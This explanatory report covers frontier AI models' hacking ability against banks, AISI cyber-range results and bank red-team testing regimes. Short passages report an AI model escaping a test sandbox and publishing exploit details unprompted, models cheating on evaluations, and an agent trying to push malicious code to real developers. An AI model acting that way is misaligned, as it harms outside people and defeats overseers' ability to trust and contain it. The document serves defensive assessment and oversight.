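# Whether frontier AI models can get past banks' safeguards, and how those safeguards are tested

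## What protects a bank and what counts as getting past it

Banks protect money and customer data with many separate controls. Some work at login, such as passwords and one-time codes. Others check who will receive a payment, search for signs of fraud, or hold a transaction until a second person approves it. A bank safeguard is any control that a financial firm uses to stop unauthorised access, payments or conduct. Since spring 2026, central banks and regulators have been asking how well these safeguards work against frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The answer depends heavily on the safeguard and on whom the model acts for.

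### One payment, from login to settlement

When an employee of a small European company logs in to the company's bank to pay a supplier, the European Commission's technical standards for payment security, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), require the bank to ask for at least two elements from three categories: something the user knows (a password), something the user has (a phone) and something the user is (a fingerprint). Together, the elements produce a code that works only once. After at most five failed attempts in a row, the bank must block access, at least temporarily. The elements must also be independent, so that obtaining one does not help a thief with the other.

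Behind the login screen, the bank checks the device and how the person uses it. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which US banking regulators issue joint guidance, describes software for both checks in *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* (August 2021). One kind builds a digital "fingerprint" of a phone or computer, and the other compares keystrokes, swipes and mouse movements with the customer's habits. The guidance rates simple identifiers, such as location or internet address, as ineffective on their own.

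Next the employee enters the supplier's name and account number. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a check that the two match, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). A new EU Payment Services Regulation, on which the European Parliament expects to vote on 14 December 2026, would extend the check to all credit transfers. The employee then approves the payment. Under the Commission's regulation, the one-time code must also be tied to one amount and one payee, and changing either makes it invalid. This technique, called dynamic linking, protects against an intruder who alters a payment after the customer has approved it, but not against a fraudster who persuades the customer to approve the wrong payment.

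Company accounts often have two further controls. The bank can limit the size, number and timing of payments, and it can require a second employee to approve certain transactions, which bankers call dual control.

Meanwhile the bank's monitoring software scores the payment for fraud risk, using the payer's past spending, the locations involved, known fraud patterns and signs of malicious software on the device. The software's detection rate is the share of fraudulent payments it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate payments it wrongly flags. A stricter setting usually raises both. The Commission's regulation lets a bank skip the two-element check on a remote payment when the risk score is low, the amount is below a threshold and the bank's overall fraud rate is below a set ceiling. If the software wrongly gives a fraudulent payment a low score, the bank may therefore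 skip that check too.

Other checks look for money laundering. Banks at both ends of a payment monitor accounts for suspicious flows, including mule accounts, whose holders receive stolen money and pass it on. Much of this work happens after the money has moved. That delay matters more as payments get faster. The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026) cites payments consultant Karl Illing as saying that real-time payments made up roughly 30% of EU credit transfers in the previous year. Once such a payment settles, the payer's bank usually depends on the receiving bank to freeze the money before someone withdraws it. The FFIEC counts irrevocability among the features that make a transaction high-risk.

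### Controls inside the bank

An intruder who enters through an employee's account or a software flaw may never face the checks meant for customers. Inside, the bank relies first on access rights. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program can reach only the systems that the job requires. Network separation divides systems into segments, so that access to one does not give access to the rest. Logs record who did what. Because administrators could otherwise undo these protections, the US guidance suggests separate devices without internet access for them, a second administrator's approval for critical changes, and logs that the administrator cannot edit or delete.

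In security, lateral movement is an intruder's progress from one system to the next, and the blast radius is the most damage a breach could do. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that banks can no longer rely on prevention alone and must shrink the blast radius. They cite figures from the security firm CrowdStrike showing that attackers began to move laterally an average of 29 minutes after breaking in, down 65% from a year before. Most intrusions the firm detected used no malicious software and moved along authorised pathways. Antivirus tools detect little in such cases, so banks have to rely on access rights, separation between systems and monitoring.

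### Model safeguards, agents and harnesses

A model safeguard is a control that an AI developer puts on its model to stop misuse, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with an attack. Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee in July that such safeguards are not universally reliable, and that they are far weaker on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Safeguards also vary by user. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened three access tiers that give vetted security professionals advanced cyber capabilities with less blocking, as its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains. A bank therefore cannot assume that an attacker's model has any safeguards. If a test ends because the model refuses, the result is evidence about the developer's safeguard, and the bank's own controls remain untested.

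An agent is an AI model that plans and acts through software tools with little human input. Its harness is the set of tools, permissions, controls and review steps that shape what it can do. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), which summarises discussions with financial firms, concludes that the benefits of a frontier model may depend as much on the harness as on the model. Test results also depend on both, because the same model can fail with one set of tools and succeed with another. Many tests use a red team, testers whom an organisation has authorised to act as attackers to find weaknesses.

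### Three ways AI can meet the controls

An outsider can use a model to attack the bank. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimates that a full chain of attack steps uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. At 2026 prices, that would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most expensive model in the comparison, and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest. These are prices per attempt, and a cheap model may need many more attempts or never succeed. The outsider also starts with no access to the bank's systems and has to pass every control on the chosen path.

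A customer can give an AI agent access to their bank account by sharing their password. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, in September 2026. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that by late October banks had detected personal agents active inside customers' accounts. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that logs in with the customer's password looks just like the customer to the bank's systems. JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup said they do not allow this. Charles Schwab said it blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move client money. Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November instead treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer.

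There is little evidence so far that customers' agents have caused harm. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. The banks also have a commercial reason for caution, since agents could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on such deposits would cost three large banks $47 billion a year. Whether an agent has bypassed a safeguard when the customer consented but the bank did not is partly a legal question. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the UK government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for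 payments by agents.

The bank's own agent can exceed its authority. It already has valid credentials inside the bank's systems, so login and device checks offer no protection against it, and the bank must rely on the harness and its internal controls. The FCA, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, lists limits on a model's permissions and human approval for higher-risk actions among the measures that firms use. This kind of failure can happen without anyone intending harm. Adrian and colleagues describe a controlled test by Anthropic, which did not involve a bank, in which a model escaped its sandbox (a sealed test environment), reached the public internet and, without instruction, published details of how to exploit a software flaw.

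### Degrees of bypass

A bypass means reaching an outcome that a safeguard exists to prevent, whether or not anyone notices. Headlines often use the word for much less, such as fooling one identity check with a fake document, which only gets an attacker to the next control.

How much another control adds depends on whether the controls fail together. Suppose each of three controls stops nine attempts in ten. If their failures are independent, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. If two of them always fail together, because one stolen phone defeats both, one in a hundred does. This is why the Commission's regulation requires independent elements, and why firms told the FCA that they increasingly judge controls by their combined effect. But layers protect only the path they are on. Aldasoro and colleagues stress that a defender must protect every system all the time while an attacker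 needs only one viable way in, and a path that nobody has mapped may have one layer or none.

A fraudster can also reach the forbidden outcome without breaking any control, by deceiving customers into authorising transfers themselves. Illing said this now accounts for about 70% of fraud volume in credit transfers. The two-element check still works as intended, since card payments that pass through it have about half the fraud rate of those that do not, but fraudsters have shifted to methods that avoid it. The Paypers, citing a joint study by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (ECB), reports that total payment fraud in the European Economic Area reached €4.2 billion in 2024 and that customers bore about 85% of the losses on credit transfers.

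The size of a security failure depends on what is counted, and a completed theft may still be reversible. Rayad Kamal Ayub, a Dubai-based executive quoted in Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026), described a March 2023 case, with no reported use of AI, at a business of Australia's Bendigo and Adelaide Bank. There, 1,598 accounts shared one trivial password. Intruders entered about 257 of them (16%) and made roughly A$490,000 of transactions, of which A$140,110 (about 29%) was not recovered. The failure could be counted as all the accounts with the weak password, only those entered, or the money never recovered. The bank reimbursed customers for that sum within four days and bore the loss itself, but a refund cannot undo the theft of personal data.

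### The alarm of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model generally. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to a group of launch partners, including JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers gained similar tools.

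The model dominated talks among finance ministers and central bankers at the IMF and World Bank spring meetings in Washington the following week, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, a global body of financial regulators, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us." ECB president Christine Lagarde said no governance framework existed for such models. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had already gathered the heads of large Wall Street banks and the chair of the Federal Reserve to discuss the matter. Several European regulators and bankers complained that they could not judge the threat because they had no access to the model.

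Restricting one model provided only a short delay, because within weeks OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored slightly higher on the UK government's expert-level hacking tasks. In May the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said jointly that frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber work, faster and at lower cost. *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that supervisors, the public authorities that oversee financial firms, have mostly responded by tightening existing rules on cyber resilience.

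### What each kind of evidence can answer

Officials and banks have since drawn on several kinds of evidence, and much confusion comes from using one kind to draw conclusions that require another. Bailey pointed out that success in a simulation does not alone show that a model can reliably attack a well-defended real target. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a bank with no recorded AI break-in has strong defences, when it may instead have poor detection or no serious attackers.

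| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber ranges, simulated networks built for attack and defence tests | Can a model link the steps of an intrusion without human help? | Whether it would succeed against a bank's live defences and staff |
| Threat-led penetration tests, authorised attacks on a firm's live systems that copy real attackers | Does this bank stop or notice a skilled intruder? | How much AI adds, unless the testers use it |
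| Banks' own searches with frontier models | What weaknesses does a model find in a bank's software, and can staff fix them in time? | Whether an outsider could reach those weaknesses |
| Offline experiments on fraud filters | How do detection and false-positive rates change when the fraudster adapts? | What the other layers would catch |
| Tests of identity checks and human approval | Do forged faces, voices or documents pass, and do reviewers stop bad requests? | Whether a pass leads to a loss |
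| Red-teaming of language models | What is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the forbidden outcome? | How much harm the outcome would do in practice |
| Tests of agents with access to accounts and systems | Does an agent exceed its authority, or fall for prompt injection, instructions that someone plants in material it reads? | How often this happens in ordinary use |
| Recorded incidents | What has already gone wrong at real firms? | How many attempts failed, and how many nobody noticed |

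## Tests on simulated networks

Much of the public evidence on how well frontier models can hack comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that has tracked this ability since 2023. AISI builds simulated networks for imaginary companies, directs a model to attack them and measures how far it gets. None of the companies is a bank, so the results are only indirect evidence about banks.

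### From single puzzles to whole networks

AISI began by questioning chatbots and then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden "flag". In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

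AISI tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards on a suite of 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is smaller than the gap between Mythos Preview's own two scores, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at these tasks.

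A puzzle tests one skill, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also criticises the puzzles as unrealistic and says they poorly represent the monitoring a real intruder would face. AISI therefore started building cyber ranges, but kept the puzzles as a way to measure the pace of change.

### The 4.7-month doubling estimate

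AISI assigns each puzzle the time a human expert would need to solve it. It timed experts on over a third of the puzzles and relied on estimates for the rest. It uses a model's success rates to work out the length of puzzle that the model solves 80% of the time, called its time horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was 16 minutes.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The previous November, it had estimated a doubling every 8 months. The newer rate multiplies the horizon by about 5.9 in a year, compared with about 2.8 at the older rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster one.

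The estimate does not depend on any single model. Leaving out any one gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and data from METR, a research non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering, imply 4.2 months. The main weakness is that only six puzzles take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable. The estimate is therefore a fair guide to the speed of progress up to early 2026, but the suite is too easy to measure what the best models can do now.

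### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges test whether a model can link many skills together. The security company SpecterOps helped design and build them, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. In The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated corporate network and tries to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones, which include surveying the network, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. Estimates of the time a human expert would need range from 14 to 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which has less in common with a bank.

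AISI used a simple harness in which an agent alternates between reasoning and action, with standard security tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) describes both ranges and reports that none of the seven models tested completed either one.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, completing it in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office-computing part of that range, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

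AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's partners also received this version. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts at first and 3 of 10 later, when a chart of the results labelled it GPT-5.5-Cyber. It never completed Cooling Tower.

All these scores depend on how many tokens the models can use. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to get further with a higher limit.

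### How little ten attempts settle

A model that solves a range in 6 of 10 attempts does not necessarily have a 60% chance of success, just as a fair coin can land heads six times in ten. A Wilson interval shows which underlying success rates are reasonably compatible with a result. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the two ends of the interval are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

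For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. The formula suits small samples because, unlike the simplest textbook method, it never gives a rate below 0% or above 100%. It produces these ranges for the spring results:

| Model | Range | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
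| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5, first test | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| GPT-5.5, later test | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5, later test | Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |

Most of these intervals overlap heavily. If two equally able models made ten attempts each at a range and solved it nine times in total, chance alone would produce a split of 6 to 3 or wider about 37% of the time. The results on The Last Ones therefore cannot show that the newer Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 or than its own earlier version. The average number of completed steps is more informative than the number of full solutions because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

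The results do show that a model can finish such an attack without human help, since one success is enough to prove it. Even the low end of an interval matters if an attacker can retry freely. At an 11% success rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about two-thirds of the time.

### Known flaws and working exploits

*ExploitGym* (2026) tests a narrower skill on a larger sample of 898 tasks, each built from a real software flaw. The flaws come from ordinary programs, the V8 engine that runs code in web browsers, and the kernel of the Linux operating system. In each task, the model has to produce a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. The researchers can switch common software defences on or off.

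Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%). If each flaw counts as one independent attempt, the Wilson intervals are about 15% to 20% and 11% to 16%, much narrower than the intervals for the ranges.

A success rate of one in six can be enough for an attacker, who does not need every flaw to be usable. These flaws were already known, so a bank that has installed the fixes is safe from the exploits. The main consequence is for banks that take weeks to install fixes, because they are exposed for longer to an attacker who can cheaply turn a published flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* does not measure whether the attacker could reach the vulnerable program.

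### From a simulated company to a bank

In both spring ranges the model started inside the network, whereas an outsider attacking a bank would first have to get in. The ranges also had no defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

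A failed attempt on a simulated network without defenders only uses tokens, but at a bank each failure gives the monitoring team a chance to notice the intruder, block the account and close the route. The chance of succeeding within ten retries on such a network therefore does not carry over to a bank.

The ranges also stop before any money moves. The Last Ones ends with data theft, a serious harm in itself and a realistic outcome for a bank. To steal money, an intruder would still have to get a payment past transaction limits, fraud monitoring and dual control, or gain enough authority to change the systems that enforce them.

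The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, concluded in July 2026 that the tests had not shown that models could reliably compromise well-defended targets. That was a fair reading of the spring results, because the simulated networks had almost no defences.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers separated the corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and set aside a dedicated computer for administrators. They also installed endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Unlike the builders of the earlier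 ranges, AISI planted no route for the model to find. The model's goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results as a rapid advance since April.

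The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Aldasoro and colleagues had estimated $5,000 to $10,000 for a full attack with Mythos Preview. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, run experiments to test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges.

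Such consistent results are unlikely to be due to chance. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is 76% to 100%, and for 11 in 11 it is 74% to 100%. But these intervals describe only how reliably a model solves Zero Energy, and one simulated network is little evidence about company networks in general.

In several ways, the range was easier to attack than AISI intended or than a well-run bank would be. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest software fixes. No security team watched the network or responded to alerts. The network was small and had no cloud services.

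Zero Energy was also harder to breach than a typical company because it had no neglected old systems and no staff to make mistakes. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the range may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and said that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

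Two models have now repeatedly compromised a carefully configured network, so the Zero Energy result overturns the Bank of England committee's reading if that is all "well-defended" means. The committee's conclusion still stands if the term also covers people who detect and expel intruders. Haigh takes the second view in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He warns that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

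### Whether defenders would notice

The best evidence on detection comes from an outside test of GPT-6 Astra by Irregular, a firm that evaluates the hacking skills of AI models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 100% on individual network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate rose from 85% to 100% on tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. Irregular also found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

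For banks, the evasion figure matters most. A model that can take over a network but sets off alarms is dangerous mainly to firms that ignore their alarms. The NCSC expects attacks like those in Zero Energy to be detectable, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The median run took 15 hours, which would give defenders some time to respond, but the fastest took only 5 hours and 18 minutes, and an intruder could start one on a Friday night.

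In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to incidents. Endpoint protection in Zero Energy partly met this goal. AISI plans to strengthen the separation between systems in the next version and to test starting positions both outside and inside the network. A range with human or AI defenders would show much more about the risk to banks.

AISI also tested these skills on a real system, its own research platform. It reports that a frontier model found a five-step path through which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data. The search cost less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the path. The model's position was closer to that of a bank employee, or an intruder with an employee's account, than to that of an outsider. The exercise shows that models can find unplanned routes in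 real systems, but the model was searching for weaknesses with nobody trying to stop it.

### Tests without model safeguards

AISI switched off the developers' safeguards before it ran Zero Energy. The public versions of the Astra models have filters and monitoring that the test left out, so the results overstate what their users could do today, though not what a model without safeguards could do.

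In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC, citing a lag of four to six months, expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. A bank that relies on developers' filters to prevent such attacks may therefore have six months or less before open models can carry out the same attacks. The NCSC advises organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

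### Models that cheat

A model cheats when it reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose of the test, such as finding the answer without carrying out the attack. A score earned this way is not useful. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Later that month AISI ran 122 attempts by seven models on two ranges, with the developers' filters off. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent mistook two real software developers for targets in the exercise and tried to get malicious code accepted into one of their projects. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the code-sharing site it was using was probably real. The developer refused the code.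 AISI found no resulting harm and stopped the runs within about an hour of a security alert.

Such behaviour can distort a small test considerably. If an agent succeeded in six of ten attempts but used a forbidden route in one of those six, its true score would be five. Testers have to read the record of what the agent did, because the final results alone would not reveal this. After the incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 records of past evaluations and began to add live monitoring and tighter network controls. It ran Zero Energy without internet access, which closed off outside sources of answers and outside targets.

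A model that cheats on a test may still be as capable as its result suggests. Real attackers also look for the easiest way to their goal, and an unplanned shortcut in a test network may resemble one in a bank. But a result obtained through such a shortcut no longer measures what the testers meant to measure.

### The charge of exaggeration

Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and committed more than $100 million to securing important software, critics accused the company of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) sets out one of their main arguments, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks but its launch caused no comparable alarm.

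The comparison weakens any claim that Mythos Preview was unique, but two models with the same skill may both be dangerous. A stronger reason to take the danger seriously is that AISI, which sells no models, ran its own tests and found large gains in models from both companies. AISI is not fully independent, because it needs the developers' cooperation to test unreleased models or switch off a model's safeguards, but it designs the ranges and counts the successes itself.

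AISI's forecast for its Zero Energy test also gives reason to doubt that testers have inflated the threat. AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, solved it on its first attempt.

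## Live tests of banks' defences

Unlike AISI's simulated networks, real banks have security staff who can notice an intruder and respond. Regulators test these defences by arranging attacks on banks' live systems. In a threat-led penetration test, authorised testers copy the methods of real criminals or state hackers, and the staff who defend the network do not know that the attack is a test. UK regulators have run such tests since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires major financial firms to undergo them.

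An ordinary penetration test looks for technical flaws, often in a single system. A threat-led test covers the whole firm, including its staff and procedures, so testers may deceive a helpdesk worker as well as exploit a software flaw.

### From scoping to repairs

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out DORA's testing procedure. A test begins when the responsible authority notifies the firm, which then chooses the critical functions to test, such as payments. The firm considers how badly a failure would harm the financial system, how easily another firm could take over the function and how many others depend on it. Its board and the authority must approve the scope. Under CBEST, the regulator first names the services to test, and the firm then identifies the systems that support them.

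In the next stage, threat intelligence, a specialist company from outside the firm studies it as an attacker would, looking for exposed systems and leaked information, and works out which groups are likely to attack and how. The company then proposes attack scenarios, and the firm selects at least three. Real attackers may spend months on this research and can ignore the law, so a CBEST firm partly offsets their advantage by giving the company background on its own organisation and systems.

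The red team then attacks the live systems for at least 12 weeks. It tries to get in, move from system to system and reach agreed objectives, called flags, in the systems behind the chosen functions. If the testers get stuck, the control team, a small group that manages the test for the firm, can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. If testers reach a flag only after receiving a login, they have shown a weakness inside the network, but they did not get through the outer defences in the time they spent trying. AISI's spring ranges had a similar limit because the model started inside the network.

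If the defenders detect the attack, the control team looks for a way to continue without revealing the test. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, the testers can finish the exercise by working with the defenders.

Once the attack ends, the defenders learn it was a test. Both sides write reports and then replay the attack together, comparing each move with what the defenders saw and did. They also work through other routes of attack, including any the testers could not try. Testers call this joint work purple teaming, because it combines the testers' red team with the defenders' blue team.

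Finally, the firm has to write a repair plan that identifies the root cause of each weakness, proposes a fix, names the staff responsible and explains the risk of leaving the weakness in place. The authority receives the plan and a summary of the findings.

### Secrecy and safety

Defenders who expect a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which would distort the result. DORA's rules therefore allow only the board, the testers, the threat intelligence company, the authority and the control team to know about the test. Where possible, these people refer to it only by a code name.

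A firm also has reasons to cheat on the test, since a poor result means expensive repairs and closer attention from its supervisor. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the firm has left vulnerable systems out of the scope, warned its security team about the test or pressed the testers for a favourable report.

Attacks on live systems can crash them, or expose or corrupt customers' data. CBEST's control group can order a temporary halt at any time. Under DORA, the head of the control team can suspend testing in exceptional circumstances, when the test threatens data, assets or critical services.

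Limits on the testers also help protect customers. DORA's rules forbid testers to destroy equipment without permission, make uncontrolled changes to data or systems, deliberately interrupt critical functions or enter systems outside the agreed scope. Testers must carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. Afterwards, they must remove any malicious software they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained. A CBEST firm removes personal information from reports before sending them to the regulator.

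These limits make the tests less realistic. CBEST testers may get far enough to launch a destructive attack, but they must stop there. The scheme also leaves out attacks that flood a service with traffic. The tests therefore provide better evidence about whether attackers can break in than about whether a bank could withstand sabotage or extortion.

### CBEST, TIBER-EU and DORA

TIBER-EU is a method for testing live systems, whereas CBEST is a supervisory programme and DORA is a law. The ECB and the euro area's national central banks maintain TIBER-EU. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes it as a uniform standard for realistic tests. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) encourages authorities to adopt it but does not oblige them to.

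The ECB has adopted TIBER-EU for the large banks it supervises directly, as Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports. In its guide for those banks, the ECB (2025) says that only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding and that they take precedence over TIBER-EU. The procedures differ little in practice because the Commission modelled its rules on TIBER-EU.

| | CBEST | DORA tests | TIBER-EU |
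|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Part of UK regulators' supervision | Binding EU law | Method that authorities may adopt |
| Who takes part | Firms that regulators ask, and volunteers that regulators accept | Systemically important banks, very large payment firms, major market infrastructure and large insurers, with possible exemptions | Firms chosen by the authority that adopts it |
| Frequency | No fixed interval | At least every three years, though the authority can change this | DORA's interval, when authorities use it for DORA tests |
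| Length | About 14 weeks for the testing phase, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks of active attack | DORA's minimum, when authorities use it for DORA tests |

CBEST's 14 weeks are a guideline for a whole phase, while DORA's 12 weeks are a legal minimum for the attack alone. A complete CBEST project takes 9 to 12 months on average.

DORA's rules are more specific about which firms must take part. A payment institution is included if it handled more than €150 billion of payments in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt a firm whose importance and risk do not justify a test, or add firms outside the listed groups. UK regulators have more discretion. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, they agree on a list of firms based on their current priorities, and can request a test after an incident to check a firm's repairs.

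The US has no equivalent programme. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that US regulators encourage tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through a simulated crisis. These exercises can reveal confusion about who makes which decisions, but they cannot test whether a bank's alarms would go off during an attack.

### What testers found in 2025

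The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and operators of market infrastructure. The testers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. A tactic is one element of an attack, such as stealing a password, so the total is not a count of break-ins. The Bank did not publish the number of failed attempts or of flags reached, so outsiders cannot calculate an attack success rate.

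The weaknesses fell into five areas:

- Some firms had not installed software fixes or had set up their machines inconsistently, and some had not properly encrypted stored data.
- Some allowed weak passwords or gave administrators and automated accounts too much access. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders.
- Poorly tuned monitoring missed early signs of an attack or the theft of data.
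- Poor separation between networks, including between development systems and live ones, gave intruders a route to sensitive systems.
- Staff fell for deceptive messages, and some helpdesks made little or no effort to check who was contacting them.

Most of these are failures of routine security, such as a password stored in a shared folder, which the testers could find without exploiting an unknown software flaw. The Bank warned that quick fixes often leave the underlying cause in place, such as an incomplete inventory of the firm's systems, so similar weaknesses return.

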